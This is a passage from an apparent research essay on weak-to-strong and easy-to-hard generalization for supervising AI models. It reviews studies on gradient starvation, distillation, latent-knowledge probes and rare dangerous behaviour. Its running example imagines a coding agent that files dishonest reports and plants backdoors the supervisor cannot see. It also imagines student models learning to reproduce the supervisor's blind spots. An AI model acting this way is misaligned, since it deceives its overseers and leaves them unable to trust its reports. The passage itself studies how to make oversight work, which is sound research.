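At the start all doubts are one half, so a grows at a rate of 3,250 and b at a rate of 250. When a reaches 4.6, the student is 99% confident on easy-only reports, but b is only about 0.31. The doubt on overlap reports has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so b now grows about 70 times more slowly than at first. Further training adds little to b, which is only about 0.58 when a reaches 10.

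With b at 0.31, the student is 58% confident in the right answer on a hard-only report, so a little noise in how it reads code would flip many of its answers. If the log were missing from its input, b would reach about 1.96 after the same amount of training, giving 88% confidence. The calculation also makes the task easier for the student by supplying the code feature ready-made. A network that first had to learn to compute this feature would have less time to learn to use it before the gradient faded.

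*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) proves a related result for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models. When two features interact during training, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper gives the example of a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Once a network learns to follow the arrows, it has no errors left to learn chess from.

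Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large output scores instead of large weights. The network can't become extremely confident from one feature alone, so the examples that feature predicts correctly keep contributing to the gradient. They tested it on colored digits whose color matched the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73% for a network that saw only gray digits. The penalized network still learned the color, but it also learned the shapes.

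The method also helped with a rare group in a task of telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photos. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photos. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell by three points. However, the digit experiment used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty. A supervisor would need correctly labeled hard-only reports to choose it the same way.

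In Oh and colleagues' proof, a small network learns the hard signal even though easy signals are available on most examples, so starvation isn't inevitable. The experiments with the most extreme bias also trained networks from random weights, unlike a language model already trained on code.

### Features that are equally easy

When several features are about equally easy, chance may decide which of them a network learns. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analyze data with a "multi-view" structure. For example, a network can recognize a car by its wheels or by its headlights, and most photos show both. Suppose a fraction μ of photos show only one. A network that has learned only wheels can classify nearly all training photos correctly and memorize the exceptions. It fails on new photos that show only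 headlights, which make up about μ/2 of all new photos.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a single network in their model reaches zero training error but has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, has a test error of at most 0.01μ. The networks differ only in their random starting weights, which is enough for them to learn different features.

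A single new network can then acquire most of these features through distillation. It trains to match the ensemble's probabilities, such as 90% cat and 10% car, and its error is also at most 0.01μ. A network that trains to match just one other network has an error of at most 0.26μ. This is roughly what we would expect if the new network learns the other network's feature and one of its own. The two features are the same half the time, and the network then still fails on half of μ, so its error averages a quarter of μ.

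Real networks showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, single networks of one type averaged 76.4% accuracy. An ensemble of ten scored 81.1%, and a single network distilled from the ensemble scored 79.0%. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained the ten networks jointly as one large model, it scored only 73.2%, so the gain didn't come from size.

This is less encouraging for the coding agent, because the log is so much easier to use than the code that every network in an ensemble would probably choose the log. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, ensembles still ignored all the complex features. Distillation can't help either when the teacher is the weak supervisor. An ensemble's probabilities contain traces of the features its members have learned, but a supervisor who never opens the code has learned none of its features to pass on.

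### A student that already has the hard feature

A student may have already learned the hard feature during pretraining and only need to start using it. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to determine whether the code follows the user's instructions.

Pretraining can change the result of the gradient calculation. Suppose it leads the student to represent the code feature three times as strongly as the log feature. The code's weight then grows three times as fast at first, and each unit of weight affects the score three times as much, so the code's contribution initially grows nine times as fast as before. When the log's weight reaches 4.6, the student is about 82% confident on hard-only reports instead of 58%.

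Burns and colleagues found some evidence that weak labels bring out the right concept. For several language tasks, they used correct labels to train linear probes on the models' activations. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models first trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for models fully fine-tuned on correct labels. Training on weak labels had therefore made the true answer easier to read from the activations. The probes were also noticeably more accurate than the students' own answers, so a student can represent the right answer more clearly than its outputs show, but training the probe to recover that answer requires correct labels.

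An experiment with images reduces the worry that the students had seen the answers in pretraining. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was 56.6% accurate on this task. The students used representations from DINO, which learns from images without labels. The larger student reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, a PGR of about 0.42.

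Moniri and Hassani describe three mechanisms behind such gains. In one, the student corrects a teacher that overfits its training data, which doesn't involve hard features. In another, pretraining has given the student a direction that partly matches the one it needs to learn. In their simulations, the student can outperform a well-tuned teacher when this match is good, but never does when it is poor.

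The third is the case already mentioned, in which the student keeps a hard feature from pretraining. The true output is the sum of two functions,

y = f(easy direction) + h(hard direction)

where f has a linear trend and h doesn't. For example, h might depend on the square of its input, so that positive and negative values cancel in a linear fit. Moniri and Hassani compare the hard part to logical reasoning, which is difficult to learn but useful in many tasks, and the easy part to the vocabulary of a particular language.

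The teacher starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on correct outputs. In the limit of many examples and dimensions, its weights align with the easy direction but not the hard one. The student's weights start aligned with the hard direction, and after one gradient step on the teacher's outputs they align with both.

The theorem concerns the first layer of the student's network and doesn't prove that the student's final answers improve, because the output weights stay fixed. The student also learns nothing from the teacher's labels about how the hard feature affects the right answer. This matters more for the coding agent, because a student that can read code but doesn't yet count faulty code as a sign of dishonesty would have to learn that relationship.

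Awano and Suzuki follow training over many steps and model a reward as a sum of tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search for each direction to a small space. The teacher specializes in one task and already has a close estimate of its direction. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in the space for that task and trains on the teacher's scores for them.

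Under these assumptions, a fixed share of the student's units for the task learn the right direction, though the teacher's errors limit how precisely they learn it. The student also keeps the directions for other tasks if those tasks have more units or matter less to the reward. Awano and Suzuki count this as outperforming the teacher, because the student learns the teacher's specialty and keeps skills that the teacher lacks.

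They tested this in a simulation with two related tasks, measuring alignment on a scale where 1 is perfect. After 10,000 steps, the target task's units that met the theory's conditions reached about 0.95, and the other task's units stayed near 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels did worse. The other task's units drifted toward the target direction, and the target task's units had not converged after 20 million steps. But this comparison used inputs from all directions, so it doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

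In both models the teacher passes on something it knows, but a supervisor of the coding agent has to get the student to judge by something the supervisor can't read. This could work if pretraining has given the student a single concept, such as "this claim is false," that responds to both failed tests and faulty code. Labels based on the log would then strengthen that concept, and the student would also apply it to hard-only reports. But a language model probably also has other concepts that fit the same labels, such as "a test failed" and "a reader would doubt this claim." The gradient calculation suggests that the concept with the strongest representation would gain the most weight, but neither paper shows which concept that is.

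### Predicting what the supervisor would say

Christiano, Cotra and Xu argued in 2021 that a model trained on human judgments might learn to report what a human would believe instead of what it knows. They called such a model a human simulator. Eliciting latent knowledge is their name for the problem of training a model to report what it knows, even in the worst case.

For the coding agent, the argument assumes a student that understands the code and can also predict the supervisor. An honest student and a human simulator give the same answer whenever the supervisor is right, so those labels favor neither. When the supervisor is wrong, the label matches the human simulator's answer, so training favors simulation. More careful labeling reduces the number of these mistakes, but it can't make any label favor the honest student.

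A preference for simple rules might still help. A student that simulates its supervisor has to work out what the supervisor would read and conclude, while an honest student only has to state what it has already worked out. But honesty is only slightly simpler when the supervisor follows a simple procedure, such as looking for failed tests.

Training especially favors the supervisor rule when the supervisor's mistakes depend on the hard feature. Suppose there are 1,000 dishonest reports, of which 600 have a missing edge case and 400 have discarded database commands. The supervisor flags 560 of them. If log and code are conditionally independent, the supervisor flags 56% of each kind. If the mistakes depend on the fault, the supervisor might flag 90% of the edge-case reports and 5% of the database reports, which is also 560 in total. The table shows how many of the supervisor's labels each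 of two possible students would contradict.

| Supervisor's mistakes | Student that flags all 1,000 | Student that flags only edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the fault | 440 | 488 |
| Dependent on the fault | 440 | 80 |

When the supervisor's mistakes are independent, the correct student fits the labels better. When they are dependent, a student can avoid 360 disagreements by learning which faults the supervisor misses. That requires reading the code, so the student learns the hard feature and then uses it to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Hiding the log doesn't prevent this, because the fault in the code is enough to predict that the supervisor will pass the report.

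The student can learn to pass every report of one kind even when the supervisor is right about most reports. This failure differs from the reversed learning that very bad labels can cause.

### How much the 2023 students copied

A perfect student would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher is right. More frequent agreement means the student shares some of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that plain training produced high agreement, often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy. But larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy those mistakes.

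The confidence loss, which partly replaces the teacher's label with the student's own prediction, further reduced the student's agreement with the teacher, mainly on examples that the teacher got wrong. In a few settings, the student matched the true labels more often than the labels it trained on. The loss also made it less important to stop training at the right moment. When the gap between teacher and student was large, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 15 percentage points under plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

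These results depend on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the student all of a model's internal features for a set of science questions and gave the teacher only some of them. The student could then reproduce the teacher exactly, and barely improved on it. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to match the teacher's error rate, the student did much better than its labels. They also added random errors to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

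In a further test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's answer. They then trained the student on the teacher's labels as before. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed some gain.

The confidence loss strengthens whatever answer the student already favors. This helps if pretraining has led the student to favor the true answer, but if it favors the supervisor's answer, the loss would strengthen that instead. Other attempts to discourage copying, such as stronger weight decay and dropout, brought no significant improvement. Burns and colleagues suggest that such methods might matter more for students that are better at copying.

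### Does a strong enough student always copy?

There is a general argument that the student must eventually copy the supervisor. The student can be viewed as comparing hypotheses about how the labels were produced. If it is strong enough, one of those hypotheses describes the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes. No other hypothesis predicts the labels better, so with enough labels the student will settle on this one, whatever its initial weighting of the hypotheses.

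To copy the teacher exactly, a student can need far more capacity than the teacher has. Suppose a teacher assigns a probability of one half to a coin always landing heads and one half to it always landing tails. Drawing each label separately from the teacher's predictions gives a random mix of heads and tails. A student with the same two hypotheses can't explain the mix with either of them, so it also needs a hypothesis about the teacher's uncertainty.

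Once the student has the right hypothesis, however, it may need very few labels. Suppose its prior odds favor the combined rule over the supervisor rule by a million to one, and it assigns each rule a 1% chance of failing on any label. Each report on which the rules differ and the label matches the supervisor rule shifts the odds toward the supervisor rule by a factor of 99, so four such reports outweigh the prior. If the assigned failure rate is 30%, it takes 17.

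The evidence supports the argument only for mistakes that the student can predict. Larger students copied less in the 2023 experiments, whereas the argument implies they would copy more if only size mattered. In Wu and Sahai's model, where the teacher's mistakes come from having too little data, the student is able to copy its teacher exactly but still becomes almost perfectly accurate. But the gain over the teacher nearly vanished when the question included the teacher's answer.

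A supervisor who misses every fault the tests don't cover makes very predictable mistakes. Future students should also be better at predicting people than the 2023 students were at predicting small models. So for human supervisors, the argument is probably a better guide than the trend toward less copying in larger students.

One response is to limit the total influence of the weak labels, so that each new label counts for less. Stopping training early does this crudely. In the example with the odds, limiting the total evidence from the labels to a thousand to one would leave the student's initial preference for the combined rule intact. But this helps only if the student already prefers the right rule. The limit also has to be loose enough for the labels to teach the student the task, and choosing it well would require correct labels on reports where the rules disagree.

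## Do language models trained on easy questions do well on hard ones?

If a student model has already learned the hard feature in pretraining, training it on correct labels for easy cases might be enough to get it to use that feature on hard ones. Researchers can test this easy-to-hard generalization wherever they also know the answers to the hard questions. These tests measure only whether the model's answers are correct, so they leave open whether good conduct carries over in the same way.

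### Easy examples that worked nearly as well as hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard examples, and without training. They summarized the comparison as the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

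Suppose a model scores 50% before training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones. Its SGR is 0.8. The formula is similar to the one for PGR, but the baseline is the untrained model's score instead of a weak teacher's.

In the main experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples into the prompt of Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows the results on hard questions from four datasets.

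| Dataset | Easy | Hard | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | High school | College | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

Hase and colleagues concluded that easy data recovers 70 to 100% of the gap, but only the estimate for school science is precise. The other intervals are wide because there were few hard questions and because SGR divides by the size of the gap, which can be small. On MMLU, for example, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%.

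On GSM8k, Llama 2 solved 4.8% of the problems without examples and 56% with eight worked examples of mixed difficulty. Eight examples can't teach a model arithmetic, so they must have brought out a skill it already had. Hase and colleagues interpret their results this way too. To check whether the examples merely showed the model what an answer should look like, they also tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the format was not the whole explanation. But they ran this check only on MMLU and StrategyQA, not on GSM8k, where the untrained model did worst.

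The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. The model recovered 74% of the gap on college questions with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones if the hard labels are less reliable. In one test on MMLU, Hase and colleagues mislabeled hard questions at twice the rate of easy ones. Training on easy questions gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. A supervisor who guesses on hard reports would mislabel far more than 20% of them.

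Hase and colleagues could not rule out that Llama 2 had seen the test questions during pretraining. People did answer every hard question in these datasets, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer.

### Judging solutions and writing them

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied both writing and judging solutions on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. A generator wrote solutions and an evaluator scored them. Both were versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics, and were trained only on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3.

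The generators did slightly worse without training on solutions to the hard problems. With the better of two training sets, the larger generator scored 32.2% on test problems from all levels, compared with 35.4% for a generator trained on every level.

The evaluators learned to predict whether each step of a solution was right. Sun and colleagues had the generator write many solutions to each problem, added up the evaluator's scores for solutions with the same final answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. This beat a majority vote by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. They concluded that evaluators carry over to hard problems better than generators do. The comparison is indirect, since a majority vote also leaves more room for improvement on hard problems.

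The pattern held for programming. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter generator and evaluator on introductory problems. With one program per problem, the generator fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems. When the evaluator chose the best of 16 programs, this rose to 10.7%. On the 100 competition problems, the figures were 0% and 3%.

Using the evaluator to train the generator helped much less. In one experiment, reinforcement learning on problems from all levels, using the evaluator's scores, raised a generator's accuracy from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems and from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones. The test set has about 260 hard problems, so the gain on hard problems amounts to three more correct answers. Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation set with problems from all five levels, so the procedure did use correct answers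 to hard problems.

The evaluators' success is somewhat encouraging for a supervisor who wants a judge of reports. They may have succeeded because a hard problem contains many steps that could also appear in an easy one, so an evaluator that checks single steps would see mostly familiar ones. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation. But the claim about the database tables doesn't divide into smaller claims that a judge could check against the log.

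### Gains that fade with distance

In their 2023 chess experiments, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 50,000 puzzles with Elo ratings below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. A puzzle's rating reflects how often people of known strength solve it. The models also improved on puzzles above the cutoff, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

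Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured this decline in finer steps, and defined difficulty by what models get wrong instead of what people find hard. For each of six benchmarks, they collected the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models from a public leaderboard. They then fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each question i a difficulty βᵢ and each test-taker j an ability θⱼ:

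P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

A language model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of answering a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. The difficulty scores also generalized to newer models not used in the fitting, whose accuracy fell steadily as difficulty rose.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. They then compared the results with those of the same models before fine-tuning.

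Gains were largest in bins next to the training bin and shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on other easy bins but got much worse from the middle of the scale upward. When the gap was large, fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy, whether models were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones or the reverse. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions. Models gained almost nothing on ARC in any bin. On GSM8k, the Qwen models made moderate gains across bins, but the Llama models did not.

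Some of the losses may come from fine-tuning itself. Kordi and colleagues took models already trained to follow instructions and adjusted all their weights over five passes through a single bin. A bin holds a tenth of a benchmark, which is about 1,200 questions for MMLU-Pro but only about 76 for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Training this way could damage skills unrelated to question difficulty. The bins that most models fail may also contain more questions whose listed answer is wrong, and learning from easy questions can't help with those.

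### Why the findings differ

Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier work, including Hase's and Sun's, overestimated how well training carries over from one difficulty level to another. They attribute this mainly to how that work defined difficulty and how many levels it used. The choice of baseline and the training method probably matter too.

Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty were only weakly related to model difficulty. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between model difficulty and answer length on MATH. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8k but −0.08 on MATH. On MMLU-Pro, most human measures had no correlation with model difficulty or a negative one.

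This could reconcile much of the evidence. If human difficulty and model difficulty were unrelated, a training set of questions that people find easy would contain as many questions that models find hard as any other set, so training on it would cover the whole range of model difficulty. Training on Kordi and colleagues' easiest bin does not cover that range.

Burns and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their language tasks. When they classed questions as easy if small models answered them correctly, harder training examples helped. When they had GPT-4 rate difficulty instead, training on only the easiest 30% or 50% of questions gave what they call very good generalization. GPT-4's ratings are probably closer to human judgment than ratings based on which models fail. However, the generalization result is an average over all test questions, not only the hard ones.

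The number of difficulty levels matters because broad groups make it harder to test large gaps between training and test questions. Hase and colleagues often compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, while Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest 10% with the hardest 10%. The drop with third-grade examples suggests that Hase and colleagues would have seen a larger decline if they had tested larger gaps.

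The two groups also measured success against different baselines. SGR is the fraction of hard training's benefit that easy training provides. If hard training adds two points and easy training adds 1.6, SGR is 0.8, even though both gains are small. Kordi and colleagues report the points gained over the untrained model, so the same result would look like almost no generalization. Hase and colleagues started with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, so a few examples could bring out a lot of latent ability. Kordi and colleagues' models could already answer questions in the expected form, which left less for easy examples to bring out.

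Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small planning problems improved performance on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did best. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning on five difficulty levels. Models trained on easier levels did not generalize to harder ones, though models trained on the hardest levels could still solve simple problems. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models learned from a teacher's feedback on their own answers, and those trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than those trained on a mix.

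### Whose difficulty matters to a supervisor

A supervisor can label what people find easy, whether or not models find it easy, so human measures of difficulty are the right ones to use, and the results of Hase and colleagues are closer to the supervisor's situation. The weak correlation between human and model difficulty also helps the supervisor, because the reports that people can judge may include many that require skills models find difficult.

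But grade level and puzzle ratings measure what people in general find hard, and the line between what a particular supervisor can and can't judge may be much sharper. In the running example, a supervisor who abstains when the log has no relevant information leaves no hard-only reports in the training set, however difficult or easy they are for the model. An average score on hard questions doesn't show how well a model handles a kind of report that is missing entirely from its training set.

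Model difficulty still matters, also because the bins where models fail may contain questions beyond the student's ability, and no labels on easy questions will bring out the right answers to those.

### What distance might say about overlap

None of these studies recorded which features each question has, so none measured overlap density. A hard question resembles a hard-only point only if it is hard because it lacks the features that make other questions easy. A question can also be hard because it combines those same features in a longer or more complicated way.

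One interpretation is that questions close in difficulty share more features than questions far apart in difficulty. A chess puzzle rated 1400 probably uses many of the same patterns as one rated 1200, plus some that also occur at 1600. Labels on the easier puzzles would then teach features that help one or two levels up but not at 2000. This would explain why gains cluster near the training level in the chess experiments and in those of Kordi and colleagues. This process also resembles expansion in co-training, where labels reach distant groups only through the groups in between.

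The planning experiments fit this interpretation. Training on small problems helped with larger ones in the same representation. When the test problems used a different representation, the gain was almost zero or negative, although training in two stages on suitable data restored much of it. A larger problem in the same representation plausibly shares more features with the training data than a problem in a different representation does, even if the same procedure solves both.

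The decline could have other explanations, however. Training on easy questions could teach a model to give short answers or stop reasoning too soon, which would hurt performance most on the hardest questions. In that case, the model might still have the hard feature but use it less.

The good results aren't much evidence about overlap either, because high SGR on college science is compatible with any overlap density in the examples. Ten examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so Llama 2 must have already learned whatever it used on college questions. It may have needed no overlap points, as in Moniri and Hassani's model.

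### Reading the truth from a model that answers wrongly

The experiments so far scored a model's answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether labels on easy questions can be used to find the right answer inside a model that has learned to give a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a plausible mistake if it contained Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he marks "24 + 13 = 47" as true and "24 + 13 = 37" as false.

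Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only prompts with Alice and the easiest quarter of the questions. They tested the probes on prompts with Bob and the hardest quarter. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Probe | AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's labels | 0.53 |
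| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct labels, tested with Alice | 0.87 |

The best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Across datasets, the share ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on review sentiment, excluding two datasets where the floor and ceiling were nearly equal. Larger and more capable models gave better results.

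This bears on the choice between an honest student and a human simulator. On Alice's questions, the model gives the true answer, so a probe can fit the labels by predicting either the truth or the model's output. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, but probes on later layers, trained on the same labels, sometimes followed the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on easy validation questions as the best layer's probe. Unlike many choices in the earlier experiments, this rule needs no correct labels on hard questions, although the results on Bob's questions helped to motivate it.

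They also used the probes to detect when a model's answers no longer depended on what was true. They fitted a detector to the probe scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions, without using any examples of Bob's behavior. For the best probes, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95.

The setup was more favorable than a supervisor's situation, because fine-tuning with Alice used correct labels on hard questions as well as easy ones. Those correct labels may have strengthened the representation that the probes later found. A supervisor of the coding agent can't give it correct labels on the database report in any context.

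The result suggests that easy and hard questions can overlap inside the model, by sharing a feature, even when they have little in common on the surface. If the activations represent false statements the same way at every level of difficulty, labels on easy statements are enough to find that representation. This is again an interpretation, since Mallen and colleagues didn't vary how much the easy and hard questions had in common. It would fit the hope that pretraining gives a student a single concept for false claims.

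### Confident errors where the teacher is unsure

A student can also be confidently wrong on examples its teacher can't judge. *Super(ficial)-alignment*, a 2025 paper, examined training with conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Strong students made mistakes in areas where they had knowledge their weak teachers lacked, and the problem grew with the gap in ability. Training through a model of intermediate size helped only a little.

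In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured such errors with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, both Llama models. They used two datasets in which people had chosen the safer or less harmful of two answers. They trained the teacher either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning on human preferences, and the student either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning on the teacher's preferences. Combining these options with the two datasets gave eight settings.

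For each pair of answers, they computed a model's confidence in the one people preferred, from 0 to 1, by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two texts. They counted a student's error as a blind-spot case if the student's confidence was below 0.25 while the teacher's was between 0.25 and 0.75. They call this "blind-spot deception," but the measure doesn't show intent to deceive.

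Such cases made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the student's errors. The share tended to be higher where the student's confidence varied more when the teacher repeated its labeling (rank correlation 0.93 across the eight settings, or 0.89 without the most extreme one). Osooli and colleagues call this exploratory, and variance doesn't explain everything. On one dataset, students of a teacher trained by supervised fine-tuning had the most blind-spot errors, although another setting had higher variance.

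The students in this experiment did little or no better than chance, getting 2,339 to 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs wrong (47 to 56%). Either they had not learned the preferences, or the probability they assign to a text is a poor measure of what they had learned. So the experiment doesn't show how often a student that mostly outperforms its teacher would be confidently wrong in the teacher's blind spots.

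Like Shin and colleagues' detector, the blind-spot measure relies on the teacher having low confidence, so it would also miss the database report, which the supervisor confidently passes. Osooli and colleagues also report a broader measure that counts every confident student error unless the teacher was confidently right. This measure would include the database report, and the share of the students' errors it counted ranged from 2.6% to 48.6%.

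## What happens when danger rarely appears with a checkable signal?

The benchmarks in those experiments contained plenty of hard questions, but the behavior developers most want to prevent may be much rarer and may almost never leave a trace a supervisor can check. Suppose a coding agent occasionally plants a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get into the software, and doesn't mention it in its report. Only someone very good at reading code would find the backdoor, so it is a hard feature. Once in a while, the backdoor also makes a security test fail, and the supervisor can see the failure in the log.

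### How many overlap points a million episodes contain

An episode is one task that the agent carries out during training. Let N be the number of episodes, r the share of episodes with a backdoor, and s the share of those backdoors that also show up in the log. Then

expected overlap points = N × r × s

If an agent plants a backdoor in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, and 1% of those episodes also have a failed security test, then a million episodes contain 100 backdoors and an expected one overlap point, meaning an episode with both. The chance of getting no overlap points is about 37%.

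| Episodes | Share with a backdoor | Share of backdoors with a signal | Overlap points | Backdoors without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 | 99 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 990 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 990 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

Increasing the number of episodes, the frequency of backdoors, or the share of backdoors accompanied by the signal tenfold gives ten times as many overlap points. But with more episodes or more frequent backdoors, the supervisor also passes more backdoors, so only a more common signal changes the proportions. If the supervisor passes everything that the log doesn't contradict, plain training favors a student that passes every backdoor unless the signal accompanies more than half of them.

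If we measure error separately among flagged and unflagged episodes, as Blum and Mitchell did, the supervisor only has to flag backdoors more often than harmless episodes. Suppose the security test also fails at random in 1 in 1,000 harmless episodes. The supervisor then flags 1% of backdoors and 0.1% of harmless episodes, which meets this requirement.

A million episodes are still too few to make use of the signal. The 100 episodes with a backdoor contain about one flag. Dividing the harmless episodes into groups of 100 gives about 10,000 groups, and about 950 of them also contain at least one flag. The labels don't distinguish the group with the backdoor from these harmless groups.

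We can measure how clearly the backdoors stand out by comparing their number of flags with the number in a harmless group of the same size. In standard deviations, the expected difference is

(s − f) × √(N × r / f)

This is about 2.8 in the example. Ten times as many episodes, or backdoors ten times as frequent, would raise it to 9, while a signal ten times as common would raise it to 31. The share of backdoors with a signal therefore matters most, and raising that share tenfold has slightly more effect than running a hundred times as many episodes. A real student also has to find the right group among far more than 10,000 candidates, so it needs a larger difference than this simple comparison suggests.

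Even a perfect signal would give only 100 overlap points in a million episodes, compared with 500 in the earlier example of 10,000 reports. If the signal appears in 1% of dangerous episodes, reaching 500 would take 500 million episodes, assuming Shin and colleagues are right that only the number of overlap points counts. Oh and colleagues' condition for scarce data is far stricter because it depends on n × p², the number of pseudolabels times the square of the overlap share. That product was 25 in the earlier example, and matching it with an overlap share of one in a million would take 25 trillion episodes. Their proof also excludes this case, where there are 99 hard-only points for each overlap point.

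Too few overlap points can also make the student worse on easy cases. In Shin and colleagues' simulations, students trained with few overlap points did worse than their teacher on easy-only test points, because the noisy labels on hard-only points interfered with learning the easy feature.

### Groups too small for the theorems

The expansion theorems don't avoid this counting problem, even though they bound the student's error on whole sets of examples the teacher never labeled. The (c, q)-expansion condition exempts any group that makes up a share of q or less, and the bound on unlabeled examples never falls below q.

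Suppose 200,000 of the million reports are dishonest and the supervisor abstains on half of those. The 100,000 unlabeled dishonest reports include the 99 that conceal a backdoor without any sign in the log. With q = 0.01, the theorem exempts groups of up to 1,000 reports, so a student could pass all 99. Adding 990 other dishonest reports of some isolated kind would bring the total to 1,089, just over the exemption.

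Choosing a smaller q doesn't help if the backdoors have no neighbors among correctly labeled reports. They are then like the group without a link in the co-training graph. With q = 0, no positive c satisfies the definition, so the theorem doesn't apply. With q = 0.001, the theorem applies because the group of 99 reports is small enough to be exempt. But the best possible bound on the error is then 0.1%, which is just enough for the student to be wrong about all 99.

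Dividing the data more finely would at least reveal the problem. Lang and colleagues usually group all examples with the same true label, but their results hold for any division into parts that each have a single true label. We can therefore treat the 100 backdoor reports as a separate part, in which a 1% exemption covers at most one report.

But the conditions now have to hold within this small part. If the supervisor passes the 99 backdoors instead of abstaining, its error rate there is 99%, and the theorems require it to be below one half. If the supervisor abstains, the 99 reports must have neighbors among the correctly labeled backdoors, and the sample is expected to contain only one of those. One is also too few to measure expansion, because in Lang and colleagues' result on estimating c, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled examples from the set that should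 contain the neighbors.

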